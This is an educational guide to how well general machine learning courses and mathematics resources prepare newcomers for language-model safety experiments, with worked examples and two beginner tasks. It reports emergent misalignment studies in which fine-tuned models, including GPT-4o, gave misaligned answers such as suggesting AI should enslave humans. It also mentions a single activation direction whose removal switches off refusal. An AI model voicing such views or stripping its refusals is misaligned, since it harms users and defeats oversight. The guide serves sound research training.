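# Mainstream machine learning courses as preparation for AI alignment research

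## What does a newcomer need to know to run a language-model safety experiment?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Most experiments in the field now use language models, which are neural networks that predict the next piece of text. People who want to run such experiments usually start with general machine learning courses, such as free video series, recorded university lectures, paid certificates and textbooks. The teachers of these courses mostly had future engineers and data scientists in mind, and some of the courses are older than the chatbots that alignment researchers study. Many syllabuses also use "alignment" more narrowly, to mean the stage of training that makes a model follow instructions. Whether such a course is good preparation depends on what a safety experiment requires, which is easiest to see from how language models work and from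 two experiments small enough for a beginner.

### Language models and their training

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Small language models have about a hundred million parameters, and large ones have hundreds of billions or more. Because the network works on numbers, a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. At every position in the text, the network then computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next.

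The measure of error is the loss. If the network gave probability p to the token that really came next, the loss at that position is −log p, which is zero for full confidence in the right token and grows without limit as p shrinks. GPT-2, a model from 2019 that many tutorials still use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Before training it spreads its probability almost evenly over them, so its loss starts near log 50,257, or about 10.8. Gradient descent brings the loss down. Software called autograd computes how the loss changes with each parameter, and every parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers it:

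θ ← θ − η∇L

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the average loss over a batch of text, ∇L for the gradient (the slopes that autograd computed), and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. A training loop is the code that repeatedly fetches a batch, computes the loss and its gradient, and updates the parameters.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token starts as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "it" can include information about the noun it refers to. A small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector into a score for every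 token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The numbers the network computes along the way, including the residual stream, are called activations. They change with the input, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

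Developers train language models in stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, runs the training loop over a very large collection of text and produces a model that can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer a question. The later stages are called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to examples of the desired output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both start from judgements of which of two answers is better. In RLHF, developers train a second model to predict those judgements and reward the language model for answers that the second model rates highly, whereas DPO trains the language model on the pairs directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Few beginners could afford to pretrain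 a capable model, but anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, and inspect it or train it further.

### The kinds of safety research

*AI safety technical research*, a guide by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes technical work as a spectrum from experiments on current systems to mathematical and conceptual reasoning about future ones. The experimental end has three main branches. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain a model's behaviour from its activations and parameters. Others build evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Others run fine-tuning experiments, in which they train a model further on data they choose and look at what else changes.

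ARENA, a London bootcamp that trains engineers for safety work and last ran in October and November 2026, has a similar syllabus. Participants spend one week on transformers and interpretability, another on reinforcement learning (including RLHF and RLVR), a third on evaluations, and the last on a project of their own. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour discussion course, also covers AI control, which means keeping a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned, and scalable oversight, which means supervising systems on work that people cannot easily check.

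Theoretical work requires different preparation, because many theoretical researchers prove theorems or develop formal frameworks. 80,000 Hours suggests a rough test of fit: whether the person could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science. A course on training neural networks does little to prepare someone for this work, so the general courses are useful almost entirely for experimental research.

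### Task A: a happiness vector

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, set this exercise for beginners in September 2025. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through a small model such as GPT-2 Small, and records the residual stream at a middle layer. Averaging gives one vector for each group, and the difference between the two is the steering vector:

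v = mean(happy) − mean(sad)

The learner then has the small model generate text from neutral prompts while a few lines of code add αv to the residual stream at that layer, where the number α sets the strength. Another language model rates how happy each output is. If v captures something about happiness, the ratings go up.

Nanda cautioned learners to leave out the first token of each prompt when collecting activations, because attention heads tend to attend heavily to it and its vector is often abnormally large. The first token makes up a fifth of the average in a five-token prompt but a twentieth in a twenty-token prompt, so if the sad prompts happen to be longer, v will partly encode length, an error that is easy to miss. Nanda also cautioned that the steered behaviour varies a great deal with α, so the learner has to try a range of values. A very small α does nothing visible, and a very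 large one usually turns the text to gibberish.

A newcomer also has to choose how to reduce a prompt to one vector, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways. An average over all the prompt's tokens includes information from the whole prompt but can dilute the signal, while the last token often holds what matters most for predicting the next one. As a control, a careful learner would also try adding a random vector of the same length as v, to check that the ratings respond to v's direction and not to just any disturbance.

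### Task B: narrow training, broad change

In Task B, the learner fine-tunes a small open-weight model on a narrow dataset and measures whether its behaviour on unrelated questions changes. The best-known example is by Jan Betley and colleagues, who released it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. In some of those answers, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

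The 20% rate is at the high end. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it comes from eight questions the original team selected afterwards for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

A learner would usually use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead of retraining every parameter. LoRA leaves each large matrix unchanged and trains a correction to it, the product of two narrow matrices whose narrow dimension is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 32 trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used rank 32, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and one pass through the data, and computed the loss only on the assistant's answers. Their study is a good pattern for Task B, though it is much larger, with eight open-weight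 models of 4 to 70 billion parameters and thirteen datasets.

To measure misalignment, the learner then asks the model unrelated questions and samples many answers to each (Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 or 100, at temperature 1). Another language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. By the convention Betley's team set, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

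The resulting percentage means little without a comparison. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on data with no malicious content and scored the answers in the same way. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, and after training on scatological ones, 47 of 1,039 did (4.5%). Other researchers had reported 4.0% for a model trained on deliberately bad code. Gupta and colleagues conclude that harmless data also causes emergent misalignment, but this test may yield a few per cent after almost any unusual fine-tuning. A matched control, which is a second model trained on the same prompts with good answers, helps to distinguish between these explanations. Domingues and colleagues built such controls for twelve of their datasets and found almost no shift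 in them.

They also tested each model before fine-tuning, and expressed the change as a share of the room there was for things to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of a bad behaviour before training and r′ the rate after. A rise from 50% to 75% gives Δ = 0.5. The starting rate matters because some behaviours are common from the outset: on their deception questions the untouched models already failed 46% to 70% of the time.

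The studies disagree about what a learner should expect to find with a small model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, showed the effect with both seeds. Across all twelve, susceptibility rose with size (r = 0.67). Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size. Their average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, but Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its score may reflect a loss of competence.

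The choice of data explains some of the gap, though perhaps not all, since Schreiber and Goldstein found an even stronger link with size when they trained on medical data. Insecure code seems to be a weak trigger in models that a beginner can handle. In the Domingues study, the average rate across the models on the original eight questions was 0.00 with insecure code and 0.18 with incorrect financial advice. OpenAI's earlier paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in GPT-4o, bad advice on health, law, cars and other subjects also caused more misalignment than insecure code, and that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. Bad advice is therefore the better dataset for a first attempt.

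Even so, the effect can fail to appear for reasons unrelated to the research question. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three kinds of bad advice, mixed half and half with ordinary chat data. Only one of the six resulting models showed the effect at a significant rate (18%, give or take 8), which the paper attributes to the chat data. Training time also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein found that one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code skill by step 8 of 40 but had shown no significant misalignment up to that point.

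### Seven skills

The two tasks together draw on seven skills, and a general course helps a future safety researcher to the extent that it teaches those skills.

| Skill | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor programming (calculating with large arrays of numbers) | Pick out a layer and token positions, average, add αv in the right place | Batch the examples, mask the prompts out of the loss |
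| Training loops | Not needed | Set learning rate and number of steps, save checkpoints, read the loss curve |
| Transformer internals | Know what the residual stream is and where to change it | Choose which matrices LoRA modifies |
| Tokenization and sampling | Handle the first token, generate text | Apply the model's chat format, draw many answers per question |
| Post-training | Hardly needed | Run SFT, know what earlier post-training the new data may undo |
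| Model libraries | Load a model, read and alter its activations | Load a model, attach LoRA, generate thousands of answers |
| Experimental design and statistics | Range of α, random-vector control | Matched control, several seeds, a check on the judge |

Task A involves no training, so someone who understands the transformer and can handle arrays could finish it in a few days. Task B requires all seven. Ready-made libraries hide most of the code, but a newcomer still needs to understand what it does to the model, as the Qwen3.8-27B result shows. That model is a hybrid with ordinary attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. In the other 48, LoRA did not alter the mechanism that carries information between tokens, which Domingues and colleagues offer as a possible reason why nothing changed. A learner who did not know how a transformer works might have reported that the model was unusually safe.

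Statistics matters just as much. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models showed a significant effect with one random seed and none with the other, so a learner who ran one of those models only once could have found an effect or missed it, depending on the seed.

### Why safety reading lists include general courses

Safety courses require knowledge that a complete beginner doesn't have. ARENA wants applicants who code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Its review of neural network fundamentals takes one optional week, and the preparatory reading takes about eight hours. BlueDot Impact expects participants to understand the basics of language-model training and fine-tuning. Many general machine learning courses teach this background, and they are often free.

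The lists name different resources. 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (June 2025), a page of 67 resources, groups ARENA with Google's machine learning course and Neural Networks: Zero to Hero, a video course by the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It also mentions the deep learning videos of the YouTube mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. The organisation's longer, undated careers guide names fast.ai, the deeplearning.ai courses and lectures from MIT and New York University. It advises readers to find out how much machine learning a role requires before they spend hundreds of hours studying it.

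A student group at MIT asks for far less. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the curriculum of its spring reading group, opens with a self-paced unit on machine learning. The page for that unit, MIT's *Week 0*, describes six 3Blue1Brown chapters, about two hours of video, as fully sufficient. Karpathy's two-and-a-half-hour lesson on building a small autograd program is optional. The six chapters may well be enough for a weekly discussion, but nobody could do Task A with only that preparation.

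Nanda wrote *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* for people who will write experiments, but he still calls fast.ai "a fair bit more effort than is necessary". He recommends the same Karpathy lesson, and in 2025 he advised beginners to start their own research within a month.

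## How much mathematics is needed, and where can it be learned?

Experimental safety work draws on linear algebra, calculus, probability and a little information theory. The prerequisites guide by Nanda and Jess Smith lists a few ideas from the first three. In linear algebra, learners should understand bases, changes of basis, and matrices as maps between vector spaces. Singular value decomposition, orthogonal matrices and eigenvalues are a bonus. The probability list includes expected value, standard deviation, log-likelihood and the central limit theorem, and the calculus list is little more than gradients and the chain rule. Nanda and Smith think that "people wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". They leave out information theory, but a learner needs some of it as soon as an experiment compares two probability distributions.

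### Linear algebra: probes, steering and projection

Most interpretability experiments use the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A linear probe is a dot product with a threshold. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The keys on the table". The researcher fits a vector w on labelled sentences, then computes w · h, where h is the activation vector at the last token. If the result exceeds the threshold, the probe predicts a plural subject. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work.

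To steer the same sentence towards the plural, the researcher adds a vector v to h and checks whether "are" becomes likelier relative to "is". The network's last matrix has one row for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with h. If v goes in just before that matrix, the gap between the two scores changes by

(u_are − u_is) · v

where u_are and u_is are the rows for the two words. In Task A, v goes in at a middle layer and the later layers transform it, so the learner cannot work out the effect this way and has to measure it.

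Projection measures how much of h lies along a given direction. If u has length 1, that amount is h · u, and subtracting (h · u)u from h removes it. Levine describes work by Arditi and colleagues showing that, in several open chat models, a single direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request. Adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off.

Projections are easy to misread because networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Levine illustrates this with five features in a plane, pointing at the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, the projection onto one of them is 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, and the extra 0.31 comes from the other feature. A projection onto a happiness vector may include other features in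 the same way. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the network uses the direction the probe reads. To show that, a researcher has to intervene, for example by replacing that component of the activation with its value from another input and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

This geometry is why Nanda and Smith want learners to know that a vector space has no natural set of axes. The 400th of GPT-2's 768 coordinates may mean nothing by itself, even if some direction that mixes hundreds of coordinates is meaningful. Task B also requires understanding rank, because a LoRA correction of rank 32 can respond to at most 32 independent directions in its input.

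### Calculus: one training step by hand

Backpropagation, the method inside autograd, applies the chain rule backwards through the network, from the loss to every parameter. The step at the output is short enough to do on paper. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the network gives them the scores, or logits, z = (2, 1, 0). Softmax turns these into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

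The three exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the second token is correct, the loss is −log 0.245, or about 1.41.

To see how the loss depends on the logits, write it as

L = −z₂ + log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum, which is just pᵢ. The term −z₂ contributes −1 for the correct token and nothing for the others. The gradient is therefore the probabilities minus the one-hot target y, a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere:

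p − y = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.665, −0.755, 0.090)

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so it raises the second logit and lowers the other two. The first logit falls most because the network wrongly gave that token the highest probability. If a step of size 1 could be applied directly to the logits, they would become (1.335, 1.755, −0.090). The correct token's probability would rise from 0.245 to 0.551, and the loss would fall to about 0.60.

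In a real network, training changes only the parameters, and the chain rule gives their gradients. If the last step is z = Wh, the gradient with respect to the matrix W is (p − y)hᵀ, which contains the product of each entry of p − y with each entry of h. The gradient with respect to h is Wᵀ(p − y), which is used to compute the gradients for earlier layers.

The three entries in the example add up to zero, because training can only move probability from some tokens to others. If the model already gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, that token's entry is −0.01, so training on data it predicts well hardly changes the model. When the model is confidently wrong, the correct token's entry is close to −1 but never below it, however large the loss.

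The formula also has no term for the meaning of the text. When a learner fine-tunes a model on bad advice in Task B, each step makes the next token of that advice more likely. The model's other answers can change too, because the same parameters produce them, but nobody can tell from the gradient on the logits whether they will.

### Probability: evaluations

In Task B, each answer counts as 1 if it is misaligned and 0 if it is not. The expected value is the model's true rate of misaligned answers, p, which is estimated by the share of misaligned answers in the sample. The variance of a single answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at a rate of 20% and 0.25 at 50%. This variance and the number of answers determine the standard error, which measures how much the share varies from one sample to the next. Sampling more answers reduces the standard error but not the differences between random seeds.

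Students need logarithms because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. For 200 tokens at 0.5 each, the product is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so software adds log-probabilities instead. The training loss is the negative average of these log-probabilities, so minimizing the loss maximizes the log-likelihood of the data.

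### Information theory: KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution s approximates another, r:

KL(r ‖ s) = Σ r(x) log(r(x) / s(x))

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. Levine points out that pretraining reduces the KL divergence of the model from human text. The average loss equals this divergence plus the entropy of human text, which the model cannot affect, so even a perfect language model would have a loss above zero.

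RLHF uses KL divergence as a penalty. Developers usually maximize

E[reward] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model may drift towards strange text that happens to score well. In the three-token example, the single step moved the probabilities from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.362, 0.551, 0.087). The divergence of the new distribution from the old is

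0.362 log(0.362/0.665) + 0.551 log(0.551/0.245) + 0.087 log(0.087/0.090) ≈ 0.22

In the opposite order it is about 0.21, since KL divergence is not symmetric.

A language model has far too many possible answers to sum over. Software samples answers y from π and averages log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). This estimate of the penalty is sound, but *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) identifies a common mistake in what happens next. Some open-source projects let autograd differentiate the estimate and treat the result as the gradient of the penalty. Autograd then ignores the fact that changing the parameters also changes which answers π produces. For this simple estimate it returns ∇log π(y), and the expected value of that is

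Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

On average, then, this penalty does not constrain the model. The correct gradient multiplies each ∇log π(y) by log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) before averaging. The paper lists TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library, among the projects that such errors might affect. The derivation uses only the chain rule and an expected value, but a learner who had never done a similar one would have little reason to doubt the code.

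Knowing that KL divergence cannot be negative also helps to catch errors. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined the values that PyTorch, the most widely used deep learning library, returns when two distributions are nearly equal. For one broad group of distributions, over 85% of single-precision values near 10⁻⁷ were wrong by at least 1%, and at smaller divergences about 30% were negative. The standard advice is to replace negative values with zero, but this hides the evidence of a problem and leaves the other errors in place. Errors of this kind affected 19% to 59% of the scores in an analysis of GPT-2 circuits, the sets of connections that carry out a particular behaviour.

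Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, finds a related problem in the gradient from the worked example. If the target is another model's distribution t instead of a single correct token, the gradient of both the cross-entropy loss and KL(t ‖ p) is p − t. When p and t are nearly equal, the subtraction cancels most of the accurate digits.

### Where to learn it

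Five well-known free resources cover most of this material.

| Resource | What it gives | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| 3Blue1Brown, *Essence of Linear Algebra* | About three hours of animation on vectors, matrices, dot products and change of basis | Exercises, singular value decomposition, probability |
| Sheldon Axler, *Linear Algebra Done Right* | Vector spaces and linear maps with full proofs, and demanding exercises | Numerical work, data, most applications |
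| MIT 18.06, Gilbert Strang's linear algebra course | Over thirty lectures with problem sets and exams, including projections and singular values | Probability, gradients of networks, much practice in proof |
| Khan Academy, multivariable calculus | Short videos and practice on partial derivatives, gradients and the chain rule | Probability and neural networks |
| Deisenroth, Faisal and Ong, *Mathematics for Machine Learning* | Linear algebra, projections, backpropagation, probability and optimization in one book | Transformers, a chapter on information theory, a gentle pace |

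Nanda and Smith offer 3Blue1Brown and Axler as alternatives, but the two suit different learners. The videos take an evening or two and give the visual intuition behind Task A. A learner who only watches them may still be unable to calculate anything, which some of the 18.06 problem sets would fix. Axler's book is for a second course. Its treatment of vector spaces without fixed axes is exactly what the guide recommends, but working through the proofs takes months. The book is most useful to someone who wants to find out whether they enjoy theoretical work.

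ML Safety Scholars, an online programme that taught machine learning before safety, recommended MIT's linear algebra course (18.06) and Khan Academy to applicants with time to prepare. It told them that differential calculus mattered more than integral calculus, so a learner can skip much of the second half of Khan Academy's calculus course. For probability, it suggested courses from Harvard and MIT. A learner who uses only the videos, 18.06 and Khan Academy will need a similar course, because none of them teaches probability properly.

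*Mathematics for Machine Learning* is the best choice for someone who wants a single reference and can already read mathematical notation. *Dive into Deep Learning*, a free textbook, has mathematics chapters with code. None of the five resources in the table covers loading a language model or writing a training loop, so finishing all of them would not be enough to do Task A or Task B. The 3Blue1Brown videos and some practice with arrays provide enough mathematics for Task A. Task B also requires the worked example above and a basic probability course.

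### Is high-school mathematics enough?

fast.ai's course page, *Practical Deep Learning*, states that "Just high school math is sufficient". The claim is more modest than it sounds, because the same page promises to teach the necessary calculus and linear algebra during the course. High-school mathematics is what a student needs on the first day. As evidence, the page cites former students who published papers, joined large companies or won competitions. These cases show that people can succeed this way, but not how many do, and most of the examples concern applied work.

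In *How to get from high school math to cutting-edge ML/AI*, Skycak describes people working in software who had done well in school mathematics, some of them in calculus too, but still could not understand research papers on subjects such as diffusion models, which generate images. In *The Importance of Learning Your Prerequisites*, he argues that looking up each gap as it appears does not work well. Someone who asks what the curly d in a gradient means, then why the derivatives multiply, then how to differentiate an activation function, is learning calculus in a bad order. Skycak promotes the courses of Math Academy, an online mathematics school, so he too has a commercial interest, and his evidence is a handful of conversations.

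The two claims concern different goals, since training an image classifier requires much less mathematics than reading a paper on a new training method. Skycak is right that calculus, linear algebra and probability build on earlier material, but experimental safety work requires little of them. The worked example needs only the derivatives of the exponential and the logarithm and the idea of a partial derivative, which a good school student could learn in a few days. Weak foundations limit a researcher who changes the loss or the training algorithm, as the KL mistake shows. More coursework may not fully prevent such mistakes, since the people who write post-training libraries presumably know calculus.

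### When the research is itself mathematical

Research in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded, is itself mathematical. The theory concerns why some of the many parameter settings that fit the training data also work on new data. This matters for safety because two networks with the same training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

Classical statistics assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl, with one best parameter setting at the bottom. In a neural network, many settings compute the same function, so the bottom may be a curve or surface. Levine's example is the loss K = a²b², with a and b between −1 and 1, which is zero everywhere along both axes. For an ordinary bowl, a² + b², the nearly perfect settings, those with a loss of at most 0.0001, cover an area of about 0.0003. For a²b² they cover about 0.22, roughly 700 times as much.

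As the tolerance ε shrinks, this area shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A bowl with d parameters has λ = d/2, which would be 1 here, but a²b² has λ = 1/2. Watanabe proved that when a Bayesian statistician compares models on n data points, the complexity penalty is about λ log n instead of the classical (d/2) log n, and the expected error on new data is about λ/n. The theorem applies to an average over all parameter settings, weighted by how well they fit. Levine calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts where gradient descent ends up.

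Someone who knows only the mathematics Nanda and Smith list can follow this example but could not prove the theorem, because the proof uses algebraic geometry. Researchers have applied methods from the theory to large networks by sampling parameter settings near those of the trained network. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) cites work on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on a 9-billion-parameter reward model. It adds that researchers had lacked an independently identified mechanism at this scale to check the results against.

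Requirements vary by job even within this agenda. Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to alignment, advertised several roles in spring 2026. Theorists needed a graduate degree in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science and had to be comfortable proving theorems. Experimentalists needed a strong mathematical background and enough theory to follow the research direction. Research engineers needed a bachelor's degree or equivalent. No role required in-depth knowledge of singular learning theory.

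Other agendas call for different mathematics. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, which asks how many examples a learner needs before its error is probably small. In the simplest case, a learner chooses among H candidate rules, one of which is perfect, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. To have an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to see

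n ≥ (log H + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples. With a thousand rules and ε and δ both at 0.05, that comes to 199. The new framework replaces the single measure of success with a family of imperfect proxies for what people want, and asks how many of them a learner must see to do well on the rest. The simple bound requires only elementary probability, but extending it takes practice in writing proofs.

Levine also describes a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate in return. Two copies of this program will cooperate with each other. The proof relies on a theorem of mathematical logic and uses no calculus. A prospective theorist should therefore look at a particular research agenda before choosing what mathematics to study.

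AI assistance may also change which mathematics is worth learning. Timaeus already uses AI systems for theoretical calculations, experiments and code, and reported that checking their output had become its main bottleneck. A newcomer who has an AI assistant write the code for Task B also has to check its output, though on a smaller scale. They need to be able to notice when a gradient is wrong, even though they may never need to derive one from scratch.

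## Are the Coursera and DeepLearning.AI specializations a good way in?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, co-founded the online course company Coursera and later founded DeepLearning.AI, which produces courses on AI. His two main programmes are specializations, Coursera's term for a series of courses that leads to a certificate, and have about 1.86 million enrolments between them. Both assume little prior knowledge, and software marks the homework.

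### What the two specializations cover

The *Machine Learning Specialization*, by Ng, Eddy Shyu, Aarti Bagul and Geoff Ladwig, is for complete beginners. They need to know loops, functions and if-statements, plus school arithmetic and algebra, and can skip the videos on the underlying mathematics. In the first of its three courses, learners fit linear and logistic regressions with NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, and scikit-learn, a library of classical methods. In the second, they train a small neural network in TensorFlow, Google's deep learning library, then study decision trees. The third covers clustering, anomaly detection, recommender systems and a small reinforcement learning model, and language models are not on the syllabus of any of the three courses.

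Ng's team launched this version of the *Machine Learning Specialization* in mid-2022 to replace a 2012 course that used the programming language Octave (TechRepublic, *Coursera releases updated Machine Learning Specialization course*, 2022). DeepLearning.AI lists no later revision. It gives the length as 94 hours, but its suggested timetable of ten weeks at five hours a week comes to only 50. Coursera estimates two months at ten hours a week, which is closer to 94.

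The *Deep Learning Specialization*, by Ng, Kian Katanforoosh and Younes Bensouda Mourri, takes about 127 hours and requires intermediate Python. The *Deep Learning Specialization Change Log* (2021) lists each of the specialization's notebooks.

| Course | Hours | What the learner works on | Use for Tasks A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Networks and Deep Learning | 25 | Logistic regression, then a network of several layers | Array programming, gradients |
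| Improving Deep Neural Networks | About 22 | Initialization, regularization, optimizers, first steps in TensorFlow | Training loops |
| Structuring Machine Learning Projects | 7 | Project strategy, with no coding | Some experimental design |
| Convolutional Neural Networks | 36 | Image classification, car detection, face recognition | General practice only |
| Sequence Models | 37 | Recurrent networks for text and music, then a transformer | Sampling, attention |

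The *Deep Learning Specialization* dates from 2017. Its last major revision was in April 2021, when the team moved the notebooks from TensorFlow 1.13 to 2.3 and added material on transformers. Coursera still advertises it as "recently updated".

Learners can take either specialization on Coursera or DeepLearning.AI. A Coursera subscription costs $49 a month, and in November 2026 Coursera offered a year of Coursera Plus, which covers more courses, for $239. DeepLearning.AI's Pro membership costs $30 a month, or $25 a month with annual billing. At ten hours a week, the two specializations together take about five months and cost $245 on the monthly Coursera plan or $150 on monthly Pro. The first module of the beginners' specialization is free, and Coursera offers financial aid.

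### What guided notebooks train

In both specializations, the programming exercises use notebooks, which are documents that mix explanation with runnable code. The learner fills in the missing body of a function whose purpose, inputs and outputs are already written out, often in fewer than ten lines, then runs tests that compare the results with the expected values. In the beginners' programme, ungraded notebooks with sample code and interactive graphs come before these exercises.

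This is good practice at turning formulas into array code, and the immediate marking catches errors that a beginner would otherwise carry forward. The exercise on gradient checking is especially useful for research. The learner nudges one number up and down by a small amount ε and compares the slope of the loss with the gradient from backpropagation:

(L(z + ε) − L(z − ε)) / 2ε

In the three-token example from the mathematics section, setting the second score to 0.99 gives a loss of 1.4152, and setting it to 1.01 gives 1.4001. The slope is −0.0151/0.02, or −0.755, which matches the gradient calculated by hand. The same test would expose the faulty KL penalty, because the code's gradient would not match the measured slope.

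The notebooks leave out most of the work that comes before and after the missing lines of code, because the course team has already chosen the data, installed the software, divided the program into functions and decided what counts as correct. In Task B the learner makes all of these decisions, and there is no test to catch a badly matched control or a judge model that scores the wrong thing. *Structuring Machine Learning Projects* deals most directly with such decisions, but it is the one course without any coding.

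Some learners discover the gap when they try something of their own. In the 2026 forum thread *Is Tensorflow dying?*, a learner starting the second course of the beginners' programme wanted to experiment with her own data but found that TensorFlow would not install on her version of Python. The usual solution is to set up a separate environment with an older version, but she wasn't sure it was worth the time. A reviewer of *Sequence Models*, on the course listing site OpenCourser, was unsure what to do with "highly variable sequence lengths". Anyone who runs a batch of prompts through a language model has this problem, but the course's transformer notebook comes with the code that handles it already written.

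### The week on transformers

*Sequence Models* has four modules. The first three cover recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, then word vectors, and then attention as an addition to recurrent networks. Only the fourth is about transformers, and it has 5 of the course's 37 videos and 1 of its 8 programming assignments, plus three ungraded labs.

The GitHub user amanchadha posted a completed copy of the assignment, *Transformer Network*. It has eight exercises, and the central one is the attention formula:

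Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

Multiplying a token's current vector by three learned matrices gives its query, key and value vectors. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. Suppose the vectors have d = 4 entries and the dot products with two tokens are 4 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2 and 1, which softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The mask, M, adds about minus a billion to the score of any token the model must not see, which makes its weight zero.

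Learners write this function and pass its test, but they never use it again. The rest of the notebook uses a ready-made attention layer from Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, and that layer also hides the three matrices. The explanation of masking is also misleading because it applies softmax to the token numbers. A transformer never does this, and the mask belongs on the attention scores. The notebook lists "Build and train a Transformer model" among its outcomes, but learners build the model without training it.

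The design is also different from that of the models in Task A. The notebook follows the original transformer of 2017, which has an encoder to read a sentence and a decoder to write its translation. GPT-2 has no separate encoder. The notebook's layers also normalize the running vector after each addition:

x ← norm(x + attention(x))

GPT-2 normalizes only the copy that goes into attention:

x ← x + attention(norm(x))

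In GPT-2 the residual stream is therefore a sum of the layers' outputs, and a steering vector added halfway stays in that sum. In the notebook's model, the next normalization rescales the vector along with everything else in the stream. Someone who knew only the notebook's version would misunderstand what Task A changes.

Two of the ungraded labs are closer to current practice. In them, learners fine-tune pretrained transformers to pick out names in a text and to answer questions from a passage. The course does not cover LoRA, preference training or work on activations.

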